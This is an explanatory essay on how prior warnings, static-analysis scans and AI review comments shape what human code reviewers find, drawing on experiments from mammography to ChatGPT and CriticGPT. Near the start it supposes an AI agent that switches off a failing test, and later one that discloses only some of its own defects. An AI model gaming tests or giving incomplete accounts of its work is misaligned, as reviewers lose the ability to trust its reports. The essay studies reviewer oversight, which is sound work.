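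Written disclosures can also be much more specific than a mark or a two-word message. An agent can write that it tested the payment form but not the refund process, which gives the reviewer a reason to check refunds even though the agent flagged no defect there. None of the aids in these experiments could indicate what it had not checked.

The largest difference between these aids and an AI that discloses its own errors is that the aids had no part in creating the problems they were meant to detect. A mark on one area of a mammogram gives little reason to think the rest of the image is worse than it looks. But when an AI admits that it switched off a failing test, the admission is also evidence about how it did the rest of the work, and a sensible reviewer might search the unflagged code more closely. Self-disclosure could therefore increase vigilance in a way that neither the simulator nor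 the mammography experiments could have detected.

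## Static-analysis warnings and the meaning of a clean scan

Static analysers have alerted code reviewers to likely defects for decades. They check source code without running it, and many teams run one on every proposed change. A clean scan is one that reports no defects. Copilot's coding agent scans its own code before asking for a review, so its pull requests may often arrive with a clean scan.

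### What a rule can find

An analyser checks code against a list of rules, each describing a pattern that usually indicates a mistake. Some rules concern only how a line is written. Others require the analyser to trace values through the program, for example to find text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. The analyser gives a warning only where the code matches a rule.

The Java function below has two flaws. It should return the shipping fee for an order, and orders of $50 or more should ship free.

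```java
int shippingFee(Order order) {
    checkNotNull("order is missing", order);
    if (order.total() > 50) {
        return 0;
    }
    return 5;
}
```

`checkNotNull` should stop the program if the first item in its brackets is missing, and it uses the second item as the error message. Here the programmer has swapped the two, so the function checks the message, which is never missing, instead of the order. Error Prone, an analyser that Google built into its Java compiler, has a rule for this swap. It was the first rule the Error Prone team introduced, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*.

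The other flaw is the `>` sign, which should be `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly $50 has to pay the fee. No general rule covers this, because `> 50` would be correct in a shop with a slightly different policy. Once the programmer puts the two items in the right order, the scan is clean, but the customer still pays the $5 fee.

Analysers also limit how much code they examine at once. Google explains in a book chapter on static analysis that almost all of its analysers examine one function at a time. They can miss a defect that arises only when two functions interact, even if each is correct by itself.

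### Fewer false warnings, more missed defects

Whoever writes a rule has to decide how broad to make it. A broad rule finds more variants of a mistake but also matches more sound code. The table shows how this choice can change what a clean scan means. The first column repeats the invented example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and the second shows a stricter set of rules.

| | Broad rules | Narrow rules |
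|---|---|---|
| Defective changes flagged | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Sound changes flagged | 90 of 900 | 3 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 91% |
| Risk in an unflagged change | 4.7% | 7.2% |

The narrow rules make each warning much more believable, but a clean scan is now weaker evidence that the code is sound.

Google prefers narrow rules. It allows no false warnings from checks that stop code from compiling. For checks that comment during code review, fewer than 10% of warnings may be false. Developers can click "Not useful" on a review comment. If an analyser gets too many of these clicks relative to "Please fix" clicks, the team in charge disables it until its author improves it. Google puts the overall rate of false warnings in code review at just below 5%.

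In these figures, Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no useful action on it, even if it pointed to a real defect. One check on a text-formatting function drew a complaint roughly once a week. The check was right every time, but its message was confusing, and the complaints stopped when the team reworded it. Under this policy, a team could disable a correct rule because people misunderstood it, and later scans would look the same as if the rule had run and found nothing.

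The clicks give Google a steady count of false warnings but not of missed defects, because nobody can click on a warning that never appeared. Published research has a similar gap. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers for security, found only 39 papers that reported the tool's hit rate. In 182 papers, the evaluation showed that the tool could find some vulnerabilities but didn't measure what share it found.

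### How much the tools miss

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, ran five free analysers on 815 changes that had contributed to known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They could identify the functions at fault in 697 of the changes. The best single tool gave a warning somewhere in a vulnerable function in 52% of these, and the five tools together did so in 78%. No tool gave a warning in the vulnerable functions of the remaining 156 changes (22%).

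These hit rates overstate how well the tools detect vulnerabilities, because they count any warning in the vulnerable function, even an unrelated one. When the researchers read a sample of 400 such warnings, they judged 7% relevant to the vulnerability, 17% partly relevant and 76% irrelevant. An irrelevant warning might still lead a reviewer to the right function, but the reviewer would have to find the vulnerability without help.

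The tools had rules for some of the types of vulnerability they missed. One missed vulnerability let a program run outside code received over an insecure connection. The analyser CodeQL had rules for faulty security certificate checks, but these looked for particular text patterns or for functions from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the vulnerable program used Windows functions. A clean scan therefore doesn't rule out even the types of defect that the tool has rules for.

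Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, write that missed defects are a limitation studied less than false warnings. Charoenwet and colleagues report that the six analysers in that study missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities, though newer versions may do better.

Charoenwet and colleagues also calculated what would happen if reviewers read the functions with warnings first and stopped after reading a quarter of the changed code. Compared with reading from top to bottom, the share of vulnerable functions they reached rose by as much as 5.7% or fell by as much as 8.6%, depending on the tool and the method of ranking warnings. No reviewers took part, so this is an estimate of how useful the warnings could be if reviewers followed them.

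### When developers ignore warnings

False warnings teach people to disregard flags. For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company, and watched most of them use an analyser. Fourteen complained about the output, including false warnings, the number of warnings and poor presentation. One recalled a long list from FindBugs, an analyser for Java, as "a bunch of junk to sift through" and said it had put him off using the tool. Nineteen said that warnings often failed to explain what was wrong or what to do about it. However, the study did not measure how often these developers ignored a correct warning.

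During one week in May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, often because the bug was real but too minor to bother with. Google later posted the warnings as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool after too many warnings they considered false or useless. Google also repeatedly found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so its main compilers now either reject the code or show no warning.

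These are a company's recollections, without a comparison group, but they agree with the interviews. If an agent ended every pull request with the same six cautious remarks, reviewers would probably treat them the same way, and might then skip the one that mattered. That would be a failure of compliance, but it wouldn't necessarily make them read the rest of the code less carefully. A reviewer who has given up on the list may even read more of the code.

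### When developers trust silence

Missed defects can have the opposite effect because people rarely notice them. A false warning wastes somebody's time the same day, while a missed defect looks like sound code until it causes trouble. Even then, the team may not ask why the scan was clean.

Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners about security analysers for *False negative* (2023), spending about an hour with each. The participants accepted that no tool finds everything but expected a tool to find every flaw of the types it claims to cover. One engineer, asked whether this expectation was based on belief or evidence, said belief and cited the tools' user ratings. Only one participant described choosing an analyser by testing several on a custom benchmark.

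Most participants in Ami and colleagues' study were not worried about unknown gaps in their static-analysis tools, because they expected manual review to catch whatever the tools missed. Yet they also said they used the tools to make up for blind spots in manual review. The researchers call this a paradox, because each check is supposed to catch what the other misses. One participant said that his organisation never looked for missed vulnerabilities and that nobody reported any. The same problem could arise with self-disclosure if developers accept an agent's incomplete list of issues because a reviewer will read the code, and the reviewer reads quickly because the agent has listed the issues.

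The interviews don't establish that anyone reviews less carefully after a clean scan. A person who counts on manual review to catch what the tool misses might review with extra care. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited participants through an earlier survey and their own contacts.

Nearly all the participants said they would rather have extra false warnings than miss a vulnerability, and some would tolerate a tool whose warnings were 80% false. Ami and colleagues conclude that tool designers should prioritize finding critical vulnerabilities over reducing false warnings. This seems to conflict with Google's experience, but the interviews were about security, while Google's limits apply to defects of every kind, many of them trivial. One participant, who worked on car sensors, knew of a single bug that had cost millions. People may also tolerate fewer false warnings in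 practice than they say they would. Another participant had told a former employer that a tool with 80% false warnings was a waste of time.

The effects of false warnings and unnoticed misses may also partly cancel out. In the experiment with red and green cues, false alarms made students distrust the all-clear as well as the warnings. If developers react the same way, frequent false warnings give them some protection against trusting a clean scan too much. Narrowing the rules would then remove that protection just as a clean scan became weaker evidence, as in the table above. Google's developers asked for more kinds of analysis once they trusted the results, but that isn't evidence about how they read unflagged code.

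### The spell-checker experiment

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people review code, AI-written or not, less thoroughly after a clean scan than with no scan. The closest substitute is an experiment on spelling and grammar checkers by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues.

The researchers asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed. One of the missed errors was "role-out" for "roll-out". Like the `>` sign in the shipping function, "role" is valid on its own and wrong only in context. The researchers split the students at the median of their verbal scores on university admission tests, and expected the checker to mislead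 mainly the weaker half.

Word's checker helped students with the errors it flagged, and the weaker students improved to about the level of the stronger ones. When it flagged correct passages, both groups did much worse with the checker on than off, because they followed its advice and introduced errors.

The unflagged errors are the closest equivalent to defects that a scan misses. With the checker off, the stronger students found many more of these than the weaker ones. With it on, the stronger students left nearly twice as many uncorrected as with it off and lost their advantage. The estimates for the most skilled mammogram readers were in the same direction.

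The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) gives larger figures for the 33 undergraduates. Those with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, and those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals cover errors of every kind, so they can't measure how much less vigilant the students became. The averages of 16 and 17 also exceed the number of places the researchers had set up in the letter, which suggests that the newspaper's count included other mistakes.

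Galletta and colleagues think the stronger students relied on the checker and stopped looking for errors themselves. That is plausible, but the students with the checker on also had ten flagged places to deal with, which may have cut their search short. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group used a checker that flagged nothing.

This is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to clean scans. The students saw a page with coloured lines under some phrases and none under others, which is closer to a pull request with a list of known issues than to one with a clean scan. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same code with seeded defects, tell only one group that a scanner had found nothing, and compare how many defects each group found.

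## Two experiments on reviewing code that already has comments

A reviewer who opens a pull request often finds comments already there from a colleague or an AI tool. Two controlled experiments measured how such comments affect what the reviewer finds next. In one, developers started from a full review by ChatGPT and mostly commented on the places it had pointed out. In the other, developers saw a single comment from an earlier reviewer. That comment made them much more likely to find one of the four bugs they could still find, but had no clear effect on the other three.

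### Starting from a ChatGPT review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, to review small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The 12 programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and half were in Java and half in Python. The researchers had planted 48 issues in them, between one and seven per program. About 30% were bugs that made a program behave wrongly. The others made the code harder to maintain, for example by repeating the same lines in two places.

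Each review began in one of three ways. Some began with no comments. Others began with a review that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, wrote in response to a one-line request for a detailed code review. The rest began with a review that named every seeded issue and nothing else. To simulate a future tool that misses nothing important, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that it was automatically generated. The comments appeared beside the code in the developers' editor, where they could keep, reword or delete each one and add their own.

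Each developer was meant to review three programs, one in each condition, but some did not finish. The researchers therefore analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that each program appeared the same number of times in every condition.

| | No prior review | ChatGPT review | Review naming every seeded issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the prior review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from it (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
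| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (mean) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Seeded issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

(The row for added issues comes from subtracting the issues kept from the issues in the final review.)

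On average, the ChatGPT reviews named 42% of the seeded issues. Developers who started from these reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no prior review. A regression that controlled for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience also showed no difference, but its margin of error is wide. If developers without a prior review find half of the issues, the result is consistent with those given a ChatGPT review finding anywhere from a third to two thirds.

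Developers with a ChatGPT review reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 (need not delay approval) to 3 (must delay approval). The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the other issues found by unaided developers averaged 1.8, and the other issues raised by ChatGPT averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly, so the small gap between the last two averages is weak evidence of a real difference. In one case, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to a method whose logic it called sound. In another, it missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

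### Narrower attention, similar effort

The unaided developers commented on 484 distinct lines in total, and the developers with a ChatGPT review commented on 371, or 23% fewer. The number of lines each developer commented on did not differ clearly between the conditions, so the total fell mainly because more developers commented on the same lines. In the Java version of a number converter, three unaided developers together raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three developers who started from ChatGPT's review raised three.

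Part of this overlap is automatic, because developers who receive the same comments and keep most of them will comment on the same lines, however widely they search afterwards. The comments also don't record which lines a developer read without finding fault. But if the developers had kept ChatGPT's comments and then searched as widely as they would have alone, each should have commented on more lines than an unaided developer, unless ChatGPT had picked the same lines they would have.

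An AI's comments are unlikely to coincide with those a human reviewer would make. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 real pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements the human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many issues they had not, about 40% of which were meaningful. A reviewer who follows an AI's comments may therefore spend time on places people usually pass over, some of them worthwhile, and less time on places people usually examine.

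The developers in the experiment do not seem to have worked less when given a review. Those who received every seeded issue still added 5.6 issues of their own. The unaided developers reported 7.7, but about two of these were seeded, since a program had four seeded issues on average and the developers found about half. That leaves between five and six other issues, so having the full list of seeded issues did not noticeably reduce how many other issues developers reported. Developers given a ChatGPT review added only 4.7, but ChatGPT had already raised about seven issues that were not seeded, and the developers would probably have raised some of those themselves.

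A prior review did not save time either. Median times were higher with one than without, though not significantly, partly because developers had to read the comments and check them against the code. Their confidence hardly changed. Unlike the students in the flight simulator, who often failed to react at all when their aid was silent, these developers kept searching, but their attention shifted towards the places mentioned in the prior review.

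Requiring two reviewers on a project helps mainly because each notices things the other misses. If both start from the same list of AI comments, the second reviewer may add less, even if both work as hard as before.

### The issues that ChatGPT missed

The effect of silence depends on the seeded issues that ChatGPT did not name. A rough estimate is possible from the averages. Out of 100 seeded issues, ChatGPT named 42 and missed 58. If the developers kept all 42 and finished with 50, they found eight of the 58 by themselves:

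(50 − 42) / 58 ≈ 14%

The unaided developers found about 50% of all seeded issues. In the break-even formula, *h* is 0.42, *d* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.14. These values are exactly at break-even because the total is the same with and without the aid. By this estimate, the developers gained 21 issues among the 42 that ChatGPT named and lost 21 among the 58 that it missed.

The estimate subtracts a mean (42%) from a median (50%), which is reasonable only if the final reviews also had a mean close to 50%. Half of the programs had an even number of seeded issues, so a developer could easily score exactly 50%, and two groups with the same median could have quite different means. The calculation also assumes that developers kept every correct comment, but on average they kept 89% of all the issues in ChatGPT's reviews. The table shows how the answer changes.

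| Assumption | Share found of the issues ChatGPT missed |
|---|---|
| Final reviews averaged 50%, all correct comments kept | 14% |
| Final reviews averaged 50%, 89% of correct comments kept | 22% |
| Final reviews averaged 60%, all correct comments kept | 31% |

The issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. Suppose unaided developers would have found 30 of the 42 issues that ChatGPT named. They would then have found 20 of the other 58, or 34%, so the drop would be from 34% to 14%. Difficulty could explain the whole gap only if unaided developers would have found all 42 named issues, which is implausible because they found only half of the issues overall. So the developers who had ChatGPT's review probably did find fewer of the unnamed issues than they would have without it, but the drop could be much smaller than from 50% to 14%.

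Tufano and colleagues draw the same conclusion without doing the calculation. They write that seeing the ChatGPT review seems to have biased the developers, who found hardly any seeded issues beyond those listed in it, and they advise reviewers to inspect the code themselves before reading such a review. They also acknowledge that the study, with 24 reviews per condition, may be too small to support firm conclusions.

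### One comment from an earlier reviewer

Four years earlier, in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had expected to find a similar narrowing. On most projects, reviewers can see each other's comments as soon as someone posts them, and the researchers suspected that a comment about one type of bug would make the next reviewer look for more bugs of that type and overlook others.

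They recruited 85 people online, most of them working programmers, and gave each one of two Java changes to review. Each change contained three bugs of two types. One type was a failure to check for a missing value, which could crash the program. The other was a wrong result for an unusual input. The shipping function in the previous section has a bug of each type, since it carries on when the order is missing and charges the fee on an order of exactly $50.

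About half of the participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the three bugs. The researchers counted how many participants found each of the other two. In the first change, the comment was about a missing value that another part of the program might pass to the function. Reviewers rarely look for this, because they expect whoever calls the function to have checked for it. In the second change, the comment was about a wrong result, which reviewers usually look for.

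| Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1, same type as the comment (missing value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.19 (2.19 to 67.94) |
| Change 1, other type (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.00) |
| Change 2, same type as the comment (wrong result) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54 to 5.81) |
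| Change 2, other type (missing value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.64) |

An odds ratio above 1 means participants with the comment did better. Only the first result is statistically significant, and it is large. Hardly anyone without the comment noticed that a missing value could crash the first program, while most people with the comment found the second place where this could happen. Participants who missed the bug said they had concentrated on the program's logic or that they generally do not check for missing values.

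Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders. A comment about an unfamiliar type of bug can prompt reviewers to check the rest of the code for it, while a comment about a familiar type adds nothing because they would look for it anyway. The researchers found no evidence that the comments distracted people from other bugs, so they saw no reason for projects to hide reviewers' comments from one another.

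The evidence that comments do no harm is much weaker than the evidence that one of them helped. In both changes, fewer people found the other type of bug when they had seen a comment. Overall, 27 of 43 people with a comment found it (63%), compared with 30 of 42 without one (71%). The 95% confidence interval for this nine-percentage-point difference runs roughly from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 11. An effect the size of the 4.7-point fall in the British mammography trial would have gone undetected.

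Spadini and colleagues argue that more participants would not have changed their conclusion, because even with ten times as many people and the same proportions, the effects would be statistically significant but trivial. That is hard to accept for the first change, where a fall from 82% to 67% would matter to a team if it were real.

Some participants said they missed the second wrong-result bug because they had concentrated on the first, which also suggests narrowed attention. But people are poor judges of what influenced them. Half of those who saw the comment in the second change and found the other wrong-result bug said the comment had influenced them extremely, although people with the comment were not significantly more likely to find that bug. Surveys that ask developers whether an AI's disclosures make them more careful could be misleading for the same reason.

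### Possible reasons for the difference

The comments came from ChatGPT in one experiment and from a supposed colleague in the other, but this difference probably matters little. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 people reviewed a code change that included a suggested correction, labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted the correction, but they accepted more wrong corrections when the code was complex.

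Labels on the code itself also seem to have little effect on developers who are used to AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, showed 447 Microsoft engineers four pieces of code, two of them from Spadini's experiment, with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or to the number of comments they wrote. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye tracker recorded where developers looked while they reviewed Python code written by people, parts of which were labelled as AI-generated. The developers gave the labelled parts the same scrutiny but spent more time on them.

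Some other studies have found a bias against machines. In one that Butler and colleagues cite, engineers rejected patches more often when a label attributed them to a machine. Such distrust should make reviewers pay less attention to an AI's comments than to a colleague's, so it would not explain why ChatGPT's review narrowed their attention when a colleague's comment apparently did not.

The number of comments is a more plausible explanation. A ChatGPT review raised nearly nine issues on average, and the developer had to check each of them against the code. A single comment takes a minute or two to deal with, which leaves most of the reviewer's effort for the rest of the code. The third condition in Tufano's experiment fits this explanation, because reviews with only four issues reduced the number of distinct lines to 407, while the longer ChatGPT reviews reduced it to 371. However, the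 shorter reviews were also more accurate, and the difference of 36 lines could be due to chance.

When ChatGPT has reviewed a whole program and commented on several parts, a developer may also reasonably assume that it read the other parts and found nothing wrong with them. A single comment from a colleague doesn't imply this, since the colleague may have looked at only one function. Neither experiment varied how much of the code developers thought had been reviewed, for example by telling half of them that the earlier review covered only one file.

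Research on warnings that reviewers could not mistake for a complete list of defects indirectly supports this explanation. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a tool called Gherald, which shows how much experience a change's author has and how many bugs the affected files and functions have had before. Reviewers can use it to see where defects are likely, but they still have to find them. Participants with Gherald found 30% of the known defects on average, and those without it found 12% (one-tailed *p* = 0.03). Thirteen of the 26 people with the tool found at least one known defect, compared with five of the 22 without it.

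The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 48 people. The researchers excluded another 42 who completed the experiment, for reasons such as skipping tasks or saying they had not fully understood the code. No group received a version of the tool that listed specific defects, so the experiment cannot show whether leaving them out contributed to the result.

Meta has run a far larger trial of warnings about risky changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, randomly assigned more than 15,000 changes, all from the riskiest 5% by an AI model's estimate, to the usual process or a special workflow. The workflow led to more comments and revisions, and reviewing took only 0.45% longer. The trial can't show the effect of a warning by itself, because the workflow also added an expert reviewer and a pop-up requesting a reason from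 authors who tried to go ahead without approval. It also can't show whether reviewers became less careful with the other 95% of changes, because it covered only high-risk ones.

The two experiments may not disagree. Both were small, and they measured different things: Tufano's evidence for narrowing is mainly about which lines developers commented on, while Spadini's null results are about whether they found particular bugs. Spadini's data are consistent with a fall of up to 28 points in the detection of other bugs, and some ways of calculating the fall for issues ChatGPT missed give a figure of about that size or less. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment in 2025 or 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers about AI-authored pull requests, still lists controlled studies of automation bias as future work.

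Of these explanations, the number of comments and the impression that a full review is complete seem the most plausible, and the two could easily combine. The evidence for them comes from comparisons that weren't designed to test them.

### When the AI finds more than the reviewer

ChatGPT's reviews did not increase the number of seeded issues found, partly because GPT-4 found fewer of them (42%) than an unaided developer did (50%). By the break-even formula, the total should rise once the AI finds more issues than the reviewer would alone.

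In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review such code either unaided or with the AI's comments already filled in. CriticGPT alone caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than the unaided contractors did. Other contractors then judged the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

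Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added a new one. They seem to have found few serious problems that CriticGPT had missed. The experiment can't show whether they would have found more without its comments, or whether the problems were too hard for them.

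AI reviewers have improved greatly since 2024. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. The researchers chose the sample so that human reviewers had caught exactly half of the bugs before the project accepted the change. Together, the human reviewers and the agent caught 82.1%. The agents did considerably worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

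The 82.1% figure combines the agent's reviews with those of human reviewers who had not seen the agent's comments. If seeing the comments had narrowed their attention, the total would have been lower. The agent missed 281 of the 1,000 bugs, and the human reviewers caught 102 of those, or 36%. If they had caught only 14% after seeing the comments, the rough estimate from Tufano's experiment, they would have found 39 of the 281, and the combined total would have been 75.8%.

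| | Bugs caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers alone | 500 |
| Agent alone | 719 |
| Both, with attention unaffected | 821 |
| Both, with attention narrowed as in the rough estimate | 758 |

Even the narrowed team does far better than people alone, but it misses 63 bugs that the same people would have caught without the agent's comments.

Developers may also narrow their attention on purpose. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 71% of the developers surveyed agreed that their reviews were moving towards higher-level matters such as the purpose and design of a change, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees who could trust an AI reviewer to clear up many defects said they worried less about reviewing at a high level. This division of labour can be sensible if the AI is reliable on the details. However, these are developers' own accounts,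 which do not measure how many detailed bugs now go unnoticed.

### Comments from others and admissions from the author

The code's author did not disclose its own errors in any of these experiments. The comments came from a separate human or automated reviewer. An agent's list of known issues comes from the same process that wrote the code, and its hit rate may be far below GPT-4's 42% as an outside reviewer. Progress in AI review does not automatically improve self-disclosure, unless the agent examines its finished work as thoroughly as a separate reviewer would and reports what it could not fix.

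Narrowed attention would do serious harm if an agent disclosed very few of its defects. If it disclosed 2% of them and its reviewers then found only 14% of the rest, they would catch about 16% in total, compared with 50% if it had disclosed nothing. So few disclosures are unlikely to narrow attention that much, because one or two admissions give a reviewer much less to check than nine comments do, and they look less like a complete review. A short admission such as "I have not tested refunds" is closer to the single comment in Spadini's experiment, while a long "Known issues" section with entries for every file is closer to ChatGPT's review and may likewise suggest that the rest of the code is sound.

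The reminder effect could be stronger with self-disclosure than it was with a colleague's comment. Spadini's participants benefited because the researchers had planted a second bug of the same unusual type in the code. In ordinary code, a comment about one such bug might send the reviewer looking for others that do not exist. But an agent that admits one function fails if the order is missing has probably written other functions in the same change. It may have made the same assumption in those, so the reviewer has a good reason to check whether they handle a missing order.

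## Programming with an assistant: paired work and highlighted uncertainty

The reviewers in the experiments so far examined finished code written by someone else. Many programmers instead review code as they write, accepting or rejecting an AI assistant's suggestions a few lines at a time. Researchers have compared how people judge suggestions from an assistant and from a human partner, and have tested whether highlighting the doubtful parts of a suggestion helps.

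### A human partner and Copilot

In pair programming, two developers share a computer and discuss the code as they write it. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared this with a single developer using GitHub Copilot. They randomly assigned 19 students to six pairs without AI or to individual work with Copilot (seven students). Everyone had 45 minutes to write the missing functions of a small password manager, most of which read or changed its database.

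The researchers recorded the pairs' conversations and asked the Copilot users to think aloud. One researcher divided the transcripts into episodes, which began when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. Some ended in "assimilation", meaning the person understood the answer, and others in "trust", meaning they accepted it without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "Fine with me". The rest ended because the person gave up, got sidetracked or decided the information was unnecessary.

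The pairs had 210 episodes, or 35 per session, and the Copilot users had 126, or 18 per session. The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as large for the Copilot users as for the pairs. The pairs got sidetracked in about one episode in eight, while the Copilot users hardly ever did.

In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who led the research, said human pairs were much more likely than Copilot users to ask critical questions and examine contributions carefully. He attributed the difference to "a certain degree of complacency". The published figures support a narrower claim because they count only episodes that ended in trust. They don't cover critical questions, missed errors, or how often the suggestions that people took on trust were wrong. Without that last figure, nobody can tell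 whether the Copilot users checked less than the assistant's reliability warranted.

Part of the difference may also come from the method, because the classification depended on what people said aloud. Someone who understands a partner's explanation has a reason to say so, while someone working alone may understand a suggestion just as well without saying anything. Four other people checked a random sample of the classifications, but the comparison is still based on 13 sessions with students, who had no stake in whether the password manager worked.

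### Doubts that nobody asked for

The pairs often had short exchanges in which one person casually asked a question and the other answered. Welter and colleagues found no such exchanges among the Copilot users, because that version of Copilot could only suggest code. Programmers could ask it a question by writing a comment in the program, but this was awkward. Current assistants answer questions readily, so this obstacle has largely gone.

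A programmer still has to think of the question. A human partner may interrupt to ask what happens if the list is empty, or hesitate over a line and prompt the other person to look at it again. A partner who asks for a reason may also expose a mistake, because the person explaining the code realises halfway through that it doesn't work. An assistant may do none of this unless it is designed to. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that code assistants typically deliver low-confidence suggestions just as readily as high-confidence ones.

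Copilot did sometimes provide useful unrequested information. Most of the students using it forgot that a program must "commit" a database change to save it. When Copilot included the commit in its suggestion for one function, they realised that their other functions needed it too. This resembles the reminder effect in Spadini's experiment, but the students learned from a correct suggestion, and an admission of doubt might not have helped them in the same way.

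### Insecure code and confident programmers

An early and widely cited experiment suggested that assistants make people less careful and more confident. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, short programming tasks with security risks. They gave 33 of them, chosen at random, access to an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The table shows the share of answers that were secure, including some that did not otherwise work.

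| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | 21% | 14% |

(The last row comes from adding up the reported categories.)

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, people who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who gave secure ones. For the file task, average trust was 4.0 out of 5 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers, though the second average covers only about four people.

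The evidence for less secure code is weaker than the table suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant. In a regression that combined the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056), and no single task showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

For the message-signing task, the assistant often suggested software libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. Many participants accepted the code without checking that documentation. If the assistant had repeated the warning next to its suggestion, they would at least have had it in front of them.

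Other experiments have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, conducted before Perry's with 58 students, Codex increased serious security bugs by at most 10%. In the other, with 25 students and professionals, Copilot improved security on the more complex problems and made no significant difference on simpler ones.

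Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one task with Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Many more people finished the Gmail task with Copilot (20 of 22) than without it (10 of 22), but none of the solutions in either condition was fully secure.

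Few developers recognised this, even among those working without Copilot. After the connection task, three of the 22 people without Copilot said their solution was insecure, compared with one of the 22 with it. After the Gmail task, five without Copilot and two with it said so. On both tasks, Copilot users were less likely to recognise a problem, as in Perry's experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

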